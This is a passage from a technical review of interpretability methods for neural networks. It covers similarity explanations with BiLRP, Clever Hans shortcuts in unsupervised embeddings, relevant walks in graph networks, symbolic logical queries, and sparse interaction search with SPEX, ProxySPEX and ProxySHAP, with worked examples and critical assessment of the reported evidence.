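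| First neuron, γ = 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second neuron, γ = 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

With γ = 0, the second neuron's negative effect on A cancels its positive effect on B. With γ = 1, positive weights count double, so the first neuron's contribution to A becomes 6 while the second's stays at −2. A's relevance of 1 then splits into 1.5 and −0.5. The total relevance is 4 in both cases, so conservation is no reason to prefer either answer. The practical reason to use a positive γ is to reduce noise. In a network of ReLU layers without constant terms, γ = 0 gives the gradient multiplied by the input, and gradients become more erratic as networks get deeper. Researchers therefore have to choose γ for each layer, and their choice affects the result, as the choice of baseline does in masking.

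### Why a network finds two inputs similar

Search engines and many other systems compare inputs. A network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The similarity score is the dot product of the two embeddings, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A word in one text therefore affects the score only in combination with the content of the other text. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that scores for single features are not enough and that an explanation has to score pairs.

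BiLRP, by Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, builds these pair scores from ordinary relevance propagation. It treats each dimension of the embedding as a separate output and propagates it back to the features of the first input, then does the same for the second input. If *R*ᵢₘ is the relevance of feature *i* for dimension *m*, the score for feature *i* of the first input and feature *i*′ of the second is

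$$R_{ii'}=\sum_{m}R_{im}\,R_{i'm}$$

In this example, two photographs each have two features, an ear and an eye, and the embedding has two dimensions. The relevances below are invented.

| Dimension | First photo: ear, eye | Second photo: ear, eye |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 (sum 3) | 1, 0 (sum 1) |
| 2 | 0, 1 (sum 1) | −1, 3 (sum 2) |

The embeddings are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the similarity is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The two ears score 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2, and the two eyes score 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3. Both ear-eye pairs score 0. The four scores add up to the similarity, and Eberle and colleagues prove that they always do for ReLU networks without constant terms.

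Propagating relevance directly between pairs of neurons would give the same result, but the computation would grow with the square of the number of neurons. BiLRP needs only one pass per dimension for each input, though this can still mean many passes. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, the last feature layer of the image network VGG-16 has 8,192 dimensions, so Eberle and colleagues used a random projection to reduce these to 100, which leaves 200 passes for a pair of inputs.

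With γ = 0, the pair score equals a second derivative multiplied by the two feature values, much as in integrated Hessians. Second derivatives are zero in ordinary ReLU classifiers, but a similarity score is a product of two network outputs, so differentiating it once with respect to each input gives a product of two slopes, which is usually not zero.

To check the scores against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that counts matching digits between two sequences of six. They trained a network until it reproduced the counts almost perfectly, then compared the pair scores with the true matches. BiLRP's scores came closest. With γ = 0, BiLRP found the matches but added spurious negative scores, which raising γ to 0.09 greatly reduced. The test assumes that a network that gives the same answers as the program also compares digits in the same way, which is plausible for such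 a simple task.

Some matches in photographs were unexpected. VGG-16 matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, much of the similarity between successive frames came from the corner flag, which did not move. A standard measure would have suggested that the network recognised the moving player.

The most practical case involved astronomical tables from textbooks printed between the 15th and 17th centuries. Historians want to know which tables repeat the same numbers, but labelling pairs by hand is slow. Eberle and colleagues built a network that detects pairs of neighbouring digits, and compared it with VGG-16 on two tables with the same content. Their network matched the right digits even when they were in different positions. VGG-16 did not distinguish between digits, and part of its score came from the table borders. Eberle and colleagues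 argue that this one pair of tables established which model was better. The pair is good evidence that VGG-16 was unsuitable, but weaker evidence of how often the new network works.

Researchers have since applied the idea to text. Opitz and colleagues describe two methods: a version of BiLRP for transformers, and integrated Jacobians, which extend integrated gradients to two inputs. Both give a table of scores for every pair of tokens. In one example of integrated Jacobians, the scores add up to the similarity of 0.618 with an error of 0.001. This accuracy requires fine-tuning the model, so the explanation applies to a slightly altered model. Without fine-tuning, the method works on any existing model but gives only approximate scores.

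### Similar for the wrong reasons

Many classifiers now reuse embeddings from a large network that someone else trained without labels for the task. If that network relies on an irrelevant detail, every classifier built on it may inherit the fault. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) used BiLRP to look for such faults. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its answers from the behaviour of people around it.

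They began with chest X-rays and PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match medical images with their captions. To imitate the early pandemic, they combined 2,597 scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 scans from a collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. A classifier trained on the PubMedCLIP embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified all the NIH scans correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%. The test set had only 25 GitHub scans without the disease, and the classifier wrongly labelled ten of them (40%) as COVID-19.

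BiLRP gave a likely cause of the errors. When Kauffmann and colleagues applied it to pairs of COVID-19 scans, they found that the similarity came from lettering on both images. They could see this without the classifier or any information about where the scans came from. However, they show only a few pairs and, in the X-ray experiment, do not test whether removing the lettering would fix the errors.

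Kauffmann and colleagues ran that kind of test on ordinary photographs. For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP traced the similarity to a logo in the corner in CLIP, but to the truck in two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The researchers then added a logo to every picture, so that the logo no longer helped to identify the type of truck.

| Accuracy on eight types of truck | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
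|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive features | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

This is strong evidence because the explanations correctly indicated which network the logo would affect, and removing the features that responded to text almost eliminated the loss.

A second test concerned fish. In all three networks, BiLRP attributed the similarity between pictures of people holding their catch to the people. On a subset of pictures with people, SimCLR fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins from 83.1% to 75.6%. The network trained with labels also lost two points, so part of the drop may reflect harder pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the training method is responsible. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph,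 and a person in the middle is often enough to do that.

The study also applies ordinary relevance propagation to anomaly detection, where a model learns what normal products look like and flags the rest. An added step rewrites the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. This analysis showed that a simple detector relied partly on very fine patterns in the background. Switching to a smoother way of shrinking the photographs, which removes such patterns, raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before they entered the detector restored most of its performance.

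### Walks through a graph

Pairs of features are enough to explain a dot product, but a deep network can combine features over many layers. The order in which it combines them is easiest to follow in a graph neural network, whose input is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the words of a sentence linked by grammar. In each layer, a small network computes every node's new numbers from its current numbers and those of its neighbours.

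Information moves through the network one edge at a time. A walk is a sequence of nodes that records such a route, with one node for the input and one for each layer. In a network with two layers, the walk "not, bad, bad" starts at "not", moves to "bad" in the first layer and stays there in the second. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores these walks.

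To score one walk, the method starts with the output and keeps only the relevance that arrives at the walk's last node. It passes this down a layer, keeps only the part that goes to the walk's previous node, and continues until it reaches the input. For a common type of graph network, the rule for each step is

$$R_{jKL\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,a_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,a_{j'}\,\hat w_{j'k}}\,R_{kL\ldots}$$

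Capital letters stand for nodes, small letters stand for the neurons inside them, and λ is the strength of an edge. This rule adds edge strengths to the earlier one and tracks which nodes the relevance has passed through. If each step conserves relevance, the scores of all the walks add up to the model's output.

Suppose a network with a single layer processes "not bad" and has these walk scores, again invented.

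| Walk | Score |
|---|---|
| "not" to "not" | −1 |
| "bad" to "bad" | −3 |
| "not" to "bad" | +4 |
| "bad" to "not" | +2 |

The output is +2. Adding up the walks that start at each word gives +3 for "not" and −1 for "bad", the same scores ordinary relevance propagation would give. The walk scores also show that each word alone counts against the positive rating and that the positive result comes entirely from the interaction between them.

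Schnake and colleagues tested their scores by building up a graph one node at a time, always adding the node that gave the highest score in combination with those already present. If the explanation is good, the model's output should rise quickly. In a second test, they removed nodes in the order that, according to the explanation, would change the output least. The table gives the average output during the first test and the average change during the second.

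| Test | Ordinary propagation | GNNExplainer | GNN-LRP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, adding words (higher is better) | 19.58 | 20.23 | 20.05 | 15.27 |
| Sentiment, removing words (lower is better) | 21.16 | 20.37 | 20.12 | 22.89 |
| VGG-16, adding patches (higher is better) | 13.18 | – | 14.04 | 7.90 |
| VGG-16, removing patches (lower is better) | 6.67 | – | 6.05 | 11.47 |

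GNNExplainer, which searches for the edges that matter most to the prediction, beat GNN-LRP in the comparison that added words. Schnake and colleagues describe GNN-LRP, their method, as systematically the best, which is true of most of their comparisons but not this one. Ordinary propagation achieves much of the improvement over a random order, and using walks adds a smaller amount.

### Scoring a group of nodes without listing its walks

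A graph with *M* nodes and a network with *L* layers can have *M*^(*L*+1) walks. With 20 nodes and three layers, that is 20⁴, or 160,000 walks, and GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for each. Missing edges reduce the number, but every additional layer multiplies it. The full list is too long to read, so the usual next step is to add up the relevance scores of all walks that stay inside a chosen group of nodes, such as some of the atoms in a molecule. The total is the relevance of that subgraph.

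Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, compute this total without scoring each walk separately. A walk's score is the product of one share per layer, and many walks follow mostly the same route, so the algorithm can factor out the common terms, just as *ab* + *ac* equals *a*(*b* + *c*). It does this at every layer by adding up everything that reaches a node from inside the group before passing it on. This is in effect ordinary relevance propagation with all nodes outside the group blocked.

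With five nodes and seven layers, there are up to 390,625 walks, but the new algorithm needs at most 25 transfers between nodes per layer, or 175 in total. Its results are identical to the old method's because it only changes the order of the additions. On an artificial dataset, scoring a group of five nodes took 142 seconds with the old method and about 10 milliseconds with the new one. On sentences from film reviews, with a three-layer network, the time fell from 316 seconds to 30 milliseconds.

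This makes each group cheap to score, but the number of groups still doubles with every added node.

Xiong and colleagues also question whether walks that leave the group should count for nothing, because a group may matter through its effect on the nodes around it. They multiply a walk's score by a discount α, between 0 and 1, for every step outside the group. In artificial graphs where the surroundings were random, α close to 0 worked best, as expected. On molecules and film reviews, other values often worked better. With the best α for each method, their method beat three alternatives in six of eight comparisons. They chose α by looking at the test results, though, so a user who has to set it in advance may do worse.

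### From walks to formulas

Walks keep track of order, which is often more detail than a reader wants. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) drop the order and gather all walks that visit exactly the same features into one term:

$$\mu_L=\sum_{W:\ \mathrm{set}(W)=L}R_W$$

In the one-layer example, the walk from "not" to "not" gives −1 for the set {"not"}, and the walk from "bad" to "bad" gives −3 for {"bad"}. The two mixed walks add up to +6 for the pair. These values equal the Harsanyi dividends of "not bad".

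The agreement follows from the general result that dividends are the only numbers, one per group, that sum over the subsets of any group to its masked score. Relevance has the same structure. A walk that stays inside a group visits some subset of it, so the group's relevance is the sum of the walk terms of all its subsets. Replacing each group's masked score with its relevance in the dividend formula must therefore give the walk terms.

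In a real network, a group's relevance can differ from its masked score. Relevance propagation runs the model once with all the words present, so the score for "bad" to "bad" uses activations that "not" may have influenced. A masked score comes from a separate run without "not". Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that a walk's score does not depend only on the walk's own features, but they consider the approximation accurate enough in practice. Their framework can use either kind of score.

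A reader then writes a query, which is a logical formula over features. The query selects the terms for which it is true, and its relevance is their weighted sum:

$$A(q)=\sum_{L}\eta_L\,\mu_L\,\lambda_L(q)$$

Here λ is 1 if the query is true for the set *L* and 0 otherwise, and η is a weight. If every weight is 1, "not bad" gives the following results.

| Term | Value | not AND bad | bad AND NOT not | not AND NOT bad | not |
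|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | | | selected | selected |
| "bad" | −3 | | selected | | |
| "not", "bad" | +6 | selected | | | selected |
| **Relevance** | | **+6** | **−3** | **−1** | **+5** |

The first three queries split the prediction into non-overlapping parts that add up to +2. The query "not" gives +5, which is how far the output falls, from +2 to −3, when "not" is removed. The query "bad" would give +3. The two single-word queries add up to +8 because both include the joint term of 6.

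To avoid this double counting, Schnake and colleagues divide each term by the number of queries that select it. If the only queries are "not" and "bad", each gets half of the joint 6, which gives the Shapley values +2 and 0. But a query's score now depends on which other queries the reader has written. Adding the query "bad" to the three non-overlapping queries in the table lowers "not AND bad" from +6 to +3, although neither the model nor the sentence has changed.

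Earlier methods scored AND and OR patterns. This method adds NOT, which can be combined with AND to build any logical relationship. The paper's rules negate only features and groups of features. Negating a longer formula would need one more rule, which is easy because it only swaps selected and unselected terms.

### Searching for the best formula

Because readers may not know which formula to try, an automatic search can look for the query whose pattern of selected terms correlates best with the terms' values. For "not bad", the values are 0 for the empty set, −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +6 for the pair. The query "not AND bad" selects only the pair and has a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for "not" and 0.30 for "bad", so the search would choose "not AND bad".

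A query either selects a term or leaves it out, so it cannot show that one term is −3 and another −1. The search also favours queries that select high values. A word that strongly lowers the score tends to appear after a NOT, and the formula does not show how strong its effect is.

The number of terms again limits what can be computed, so Schnake and colleagues include only sets of up to four features. For a sentence of 20 words, this cuts the number of terms from over a million to about 6,200, but it misses any effect that needs five or more words together. For text, they also require that each group in a formula consist of neighbouring words, that each word appear only once and that the formula contain at most two ANDs. These limits keep the formulas short, so a short formula is weak evidence that the model's behaviour is simple.

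### Sentences, faces and a molecule

Schnake and colleagues first compared query scores with human judgements, using BERT, an older language model, trained to rate film reviews. They scored each phrase with two queries. One selects every term that includes any word of the phrase, so its score includes the phrase's interactions with the rest of the text. The other adds "AND NOT" to exclude terms that contain any word outside the phrase. When the terms are dividends, this second query gives the model's output for the phrase alone minus its output for a fully masked input, which is the score Archipelago uses.

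The query that excludes context agreed better with the dataset in which people had rated phrases without seeing the rest of the sentence. The query that includes context agreed better with the other dataset, in which people had marked evidence after reading the whole review. An explanation can therefore appear wrong merely because the annotators were answering a different question. However, like the Archipelago test, this comparison measures agreement with people, not with the model.

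The second test removed or added words and recorded the model's score for the correct class. When the aim was to lower the score as much as possible, removing words from 170 sentences in the order suggested by the queries gave an area under the curve of −0.39, compared with 0.14 for ordinary relevance propagation and 3.91 for a random order. On 97 longer reviews, the figures were −5.42, −4.78 and 0.27 respectively. The queries had an advantage in this comparison because they re-estimated the output for the whole set of removed words at each step, while the other methods followed a ranking fixed at the start. The results still confirm that the queries predict the effect of removing several words better than a sum of single scores does.

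Schnake and colleagues tried the automatic search on 36 sentences in which "but" separates two opposing opinions, such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so." The best formula for this sentence was "delightfully AND NOT (strange it is)". Across the sentences, 83.9% of the best formulas included words from the second part and 93.5% excluded words from the first. They concluded that the model ignores the first part, and checked this by giving it only the second part of 410 such sentences. Accuracy fell from 84.63% to 84.39%, a net difference of one sentence.

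The check is a good idea, since a formula that describes the model should predict its behavior on new inputs. But the test used sentences whose second part agrees with the correct answer, so a model that weighs both parts would also do well when given only the second. Comparing the model's output on each full sentence with its output on the second part alone would test the claim more directly.

For images, Schnake and colleagues explained a model that recognises facial expressions, after an image segmentation program had divided each face into eyes, mouth and everything else. In a happy face, "mouth AND NOT eyes" had a high score, and in a sad face "eyes AND NOT mouth" did. "Eyes AND mouth" had little effect in either. The formula "mouth AND NOT eyes" selects both the term for the mouth alone and the joint term of the mouth and the rest of the face. In another face, which they broke down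 into its separate terms, the two largest were this joint term and the term for the rest of the face alone.

They also used the query "NOT mouth" to predict the model's output if a mask covered the mouth. The query's score correlated with the model's output on images in which they had painted over the mouth, and the same was true for the eyes. The terms came from running the model on the complete face, so the correlation suggests that the relevance of a group can approximate its masked score, at least for large parts of an image.

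In the chemical example, a neural network predicted the energy of a malondialdehyde molecule as one of its hydrogen atoms moved from one oxygen atom to another. Chemists already write energy as a sum of contributions from single atoms, pairs, triples and so on, defined in the same way as dividends, so the terms have a familiar meaning here. The score for "oxygen AND hydrogen" closely followed the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy between two atoms at a given distance, while the score for oxygen alone did not. Chemists would expect this, but the example covers a single reaction, and any score that depends mainly on the distance between the two atoms would probably show a similar pattern.

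### The pieces inside the formula

Schnake and colleagues present their formulas as human-readable and closer to human reasoning than heatmaps, but they did not test this with readers. The notation is also easy to misread. "Bad AND NOT not" describes a term in the calculation, even though the sentence contains "not". A group of words counts as present if any one of them is, so "(delightfully so) AND film" would select a term that contains "so" and "film" but not "delightfully". Someone who knows ordinary logic would probably expect the formula to require the whole phrase.

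A formula is also only as clear as the pieces it connects. In a sentence, the pieces are words, and "not AND bad" is easy to understand. In the molecule, they are atoms that a chemist can name. In the face, "mouth" and "eyes" are meaningful because the researchers chose to look for those parts and outlined them with a separate program. If the same image were cut into 196 square patches, the search might return "patch 87 AND NOT patch 45", and someone would have to look at those patches and decide what they show, as with a heatmap.

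## Finding the few combinations that matter, and whether they are concepts

An image cut into 196 patches contains 19,110 pairs of patches, 1.2 million triples and about 60 million sets of four. The number of sets of size *d* among *n* features grows roughly as *n*^*d*, so a review of 1,000 words has more than eight trillion sets of five. In practice, this growth limits indices such as Faith-Shap to about 20 features, or a few dozen if they are computed only for pairs.

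These numbers matter less if nearly all the combinations have no effect. Researchers call a model's interactions sparse when a small number of them account for almost all of its behaviour on masked versions of an input. Explaining the model then means finding those few, and since 2025 a group mainly at the University of California, Berkeley has greatly reduced the computation this takes. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University goes further and concludes from sparsity that the few combinations are symbolic concepts the network has learned.

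### Terms that change sign

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do not search for dividends directly. They write the masked score as a Fourier transform, a sum in which every set of features *T* has one coefficient *F*(*T*):

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

A term counts as positive if an even number of its features are present and as negative if an odd number are. It therefore changes sign whenever one of its features appears or disappears. "Not bad" has coefficients of −0.5 for the empty set, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair, which reproduce the four masked scores:

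| Words kept | Constant | "not" | "bad" | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| "bad" | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| "not bad" | −0.5 | +1 | 0 | +1.5 | +2 |

These coefficients contain the same information as the dividends, and a short formula converts one into the other:

$$m(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T)$$

For the pair, this gives 4 × 1.5 = 6. The method takes this indirect route because the masked scores are noisy. The dividend of five features adds and subtracts 32 of these scores at full weight, so small errors can build up. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all masks, so small errors stay small. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier method from the same group, which searched for dividends, failed in practice for this reason.

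### Masks that work like a code

SPEX has to find the large coefficients without knowing which sets they belong to. It starts with eight random on-off patterns over the features and combines them in every possible way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 masks. It runs the model on these masks and transforms the outputs into 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of an enormous number of sets. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the totals contain just one large coefficient and approximate its size.

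To learn which set of features a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with some features flipped, so that present features are masked and masked features are present. The coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its features are flipped. In a seven-word sentence, three rounds are enough to identify the word if the coefficient belongs to a single one. The first round flips words 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second flips words 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third flips words 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the sign changes in the first and third rounds but not the second, the word is number 5. Three rounds are not enough if the coefficient might belong to a pair, because words 1 and 4 together produce the same pattern of signs as word 5.

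Telecommunications engineers solved a similar problem with error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message even if some of its bits arrive wrong. Kang and colleagues take their flips from one family of these codes, BCH codes. The decoder gets the observed pattern of sign changes and a row of zeros, one for each feature, and treats the features in the unknown set as errors in that row. With the settings in the paper, decoding is guaranteed to work if the features in the set and the misread signs total at most five, so the decoder can recover a set of three features even if two signs are misread.

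SPEX does all this for three independent families of 256 masks. When it identifies a set, it subtracts that set's contribution from the totals in all three families, which may leave another total with only one large coefficient. It repeats this until it can decode nothing more. The terms it found form a surrogate, a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask. Users can then calculate Shapley values and the usual interaction indices from the surrogate without running the model again.

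The number of model runs SPEX needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, from about 21,500 for 12 to 36 features to 43,000 for about 1,000 to 2,000. That is far fewer than eight trillion combinations, but still a lot for a single explanation. SPEX saves nothing on short inputs, since a 14-word sentence has only 16,384 masked versions and one could run them all.

### How well a short formula predicts the model

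Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured faithfulness with *R*², which is 1 if the surrogate predicts every output exactly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. The inputs were film reviews, questions about a paragraph that require counting or arithmetic (DROP), and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA).

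| Input | SPEX | Best method for single features | Best index for larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | too slow |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

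On short reviews, SPEX is no better than the indices that list every combination. It is useful because it still runs on inputs that are too long for them. Kang and colleagues report that it outperforms single-feature methods by up to 20% on large inputs, which matches the result on the longest reviews (0.71 against 0.59). On DROP, the relative gain ranges from under 10% to more than 50%.

These figures mostly describe text with many words missing. A random mask keeps each word with probability one half, so nearly all masked versions of a 1,000-word review retain between 450 and 550 words. A surrogate could predict the model's output well on such versions but badly on the review with only two words missing. The researchers partly addressed this by masking only the features that each method ranked as most influential. On long inputs, masking the features SPEX ranked highest again changed the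 output more than masking those ranked highest by the single-feature methods.

In HotpotQA, people marked the sentences needed to answer each question. The combinations that SPEX ranked highest contained more of these sentences than the top combinations from two indices that score sets of up to three. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's top triple consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

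Kang and colleagues used SPEX to examine language models' mistakes on a modified trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle. In their version, the trolley heads away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, and a final sentence adds that pulling might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". GPT-4o mini rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version. A small Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time, and SPEX indicated that many words in the final sentence counted against the correct answer. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. Most answers were still wrong, but the improvement is better evidence for the Llama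 explanation than plausibility alone is for the GPT-4o mini one.

### Trees that find combinations step by step

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a second regularity, which is that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among its subsets.

To measure this, they list the largest Fourier coefficients for an input, remove one feature at a time from each set on the list, and count how often the resulting set is also on the list. Suppose the list contains the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Removing feature 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing feature 1 leaves {3}, which is not. So {1, 3} scores one half, the other sets score 1, and the average is 87.5%. On 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the average was consistently above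 80%.

This figure should be read with care because a single feature always scores 1 when the empty set is on the list, so a list of mostly single words would score very well. The figure also describes Fourier coefficients, not dividends. If a model outputs 12 only when three features are all present, its only nonzero dividend is the triple's, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients have a size of 1.5. Such a model scores 100% even though no single feature or pair affects the output on its own. Butler and colleagues also used a stricter measure that requires every subset to be on the list. Scores on this measure fell somewhat as the list grew but still supported a hierarchy.

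ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. A tree splits the masks by whether one feature is present, then by whether another is, so a path with three splits can represent an interaction of three features. The training algorithm always chooses the split that reduces the error most at that point, so it finds a combination more easily if one of the combination's features affects the average output on its own. In the example with three features, each feature does, because the output averages 3 over random masks that keep it and 0 over masks that remove it.

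If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, keeping either feature leaves the average output at 0.5, so a tree gains nothing by splitting on it. The boosted trees performed poorly in simulations with interactions of this type, each among five features and without any smaller interactions. SPEX does not have this weakness because it does not rely on a hierarchy.

The Fourier coefficients of a tree can be computed exactly, and about 200 of them were as faithful as the full set. ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs. It was only about three times faster with a small language model and five times faster with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

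The same procedure works on anything that can be switched on and off. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, as features in three layers of a Llama model. They switched off random subsets and used the fitted interactions to decide which heads to keep. On history questions, the reduced models were more accurate than models whose heads were chosen by scoring each one separately. They also treated an image classifier's 50,000 training images as features, using results from 300,000 earlier training runs. ProxySPEX found near-duplicate images whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

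### Correcting the trees

A surrogate can be a little wrong everywhere, and interactions computed from it are then the interactions of the surrogate. ProxySHAP, which *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduced in May 2026, handles this by splitting the problem in two. Because the indices are linear, a model's score is the surrogate's score plus the score of the difference between them:

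$$I_S(v)=I_S(\hat v)+I_S(v-\hat v)$$

The surrogate *v̂* is again a set of boosted trees. Each leaf of a tree is a rule that requires some features to be present and others to be absent. A simple formula gives the interactions for each rule, so ProxySHAP gets the exact score of a combination by adding up the contributions of the leaves. ProxySPEX computes scores from Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow fourfold with each extra level of a tree. ProxySHAP avoids this growth and also works for more indices.

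ProxySHAP estimates the remaining part, *v* − *v̂*, from the same masked outputs. This correction reliably improves scores for single features, but for larger sets it can add more error than it removes. The paper proves an upper bound on the correction's variance that grows as *n*^(*k*−1) divided by the number of model runs, for combinations of *k* ≥ 2 features among *n*. For triples among 100 features, keeping this bound small would take far more than 10,000 runs. The paper therefore recommends the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

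ProxySHAP was tested on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs. Where the true scores could be computed, it had a lower error than ProxySPEX when there were few model runs, and a lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, when there were many, often by several orders of magnitude. Many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which ProxySHAP's own boosted trees should imitate easily, but it kept its advantage on other kinds of model.

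It also handled more than 1,000 features. For 200 image-text pairs and two versions of CLIP, it gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and a regression-based method with the same amount of computation. True scores were not available for CLIP, so this comparison measured how the model's output changed as the highest-ranked features were added or removed. The correction did not help for CLIP and made the computation about ten times slower.

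### From a few interactions to symbols

All these methods use sparsity to make the search possible, but Zhang's group treats it as a discovery about neural networks. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, give the example "he is a green hand". In a language model, "green" and "hand" together may move the output towards the meaning "beginner", and masking either word removes the effect. Li and Zhang call such a set of features an interaction concept. "Concept" has a narrower meaning here than usual, because nobody has to recognise or name the combination.

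The group's recent work uses two kinds of term. An AND term contributes its effect only if all its features are present, as a dividend does. An OR term contributes if at least one of them is. The AND-OR model adds them up:

$$h(S)=\sum_{T}I^{\text{and}}_T\,[T\subseteq S]+\sum_{T}I^{\text{or}}_T\,[T\cap S\neq\varnothing]$$

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Many sets of effects would fit the same masked scores, so the researchers look for the set whose effects have the smallest total size. The set must match the network's output on every masked input to within 2% of the average difference between the outputs for the complete and the fully masked input. An effect larger than this tolerance counts as salient.

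*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) applied this to four image networks, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes. With ten features, the image and language models have about 2,000 possible AND and OR effects. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, with no clear trend by model size. The 100 largest effects and a constant reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs with an *R*² of 0.997.

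They then looked for the same interactions in different inputs. For a network that detects eyeglasses, they took 50 photographs of faces, divided each into nine parts such as the left eye and the nose, and listed the 100 most frequent salient interactions. On average, this list covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face. A similar list for 100 motorbike shapes, also divided into nine parts, covered 68.7%. Nine parts allow about 1,000 AND and OR terms, so a random list of 100 would cover about 10%.

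### Why interactions might be sparse

The group has also tried to prove that sparsity must occur. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the network has no interactions above a certain order, that its confidence rises as less of the input is hidden, and that its confidence does not collapse on masked inputs. The 2026 version drops the limit on order and requires two properties of *v̄*(*k*), the network's average output over all masks that keep exactly *k* features.

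Monotonicity means that this average rises with *k*. Smoothness means that it does not bend sharply:

$$\bigl|\bar v(k+2)-2\bar v(k+1)+\bar v(k)\bigr|\le \frac{C}{n}$$

"Not bad" violates monotonicity because the average falls from 0 with no words to −2 with one word, before rising to +2 with both. Zhang and colleagues expect such exceptions to average out when there are many masks, and they report that most of the inputs they examined satisfied both conditions.

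However, the average can be smooth even when a model has many interactions. For example, suppose the separate effects of ten features add up to a steadily rising output. If 22 of the 45 pairs are then given an extra effect of +1 and another 22 an effect of −1, the model has 44 strong interactions, but *v̄*(*k*) does not change because the positive and negative effects cancel in the average for every *k*.

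Zhang and colleagues account for this with a factor η, which is close to 0 if the effects of each order mostly cancel and close to 1 if they do not. Their upper limit on the number of salient interactions is proportional to 1/η. They measure η in trained networks rather than deriving it from the two conditions. It was above 0.1 for 96.6% of the inputs to language models and 86.9% of those to image networks. But measuring η requires computing the interaction effects first, and the theory is meant to predict how many of these are salient. The result is therefore partly a theorem and partly an observation about the tested models.

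### Which results count as evidence

Li and Zhang were the first to question their own group's claim, noting that interaction effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the network's output with no further meaning. Dividends reproduce the masked scores of any function. Even if the 1,024 masked versions of a ten-word sentence were assigned random numbers, the dividends would reproduce those numbers exactly.

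Sparsity is different, because random outputs would need about a thousand terms even though the search for the smallest total effect favours short lists. The 2026 result therefore shows that these networks behave regularly on these masked inputs.

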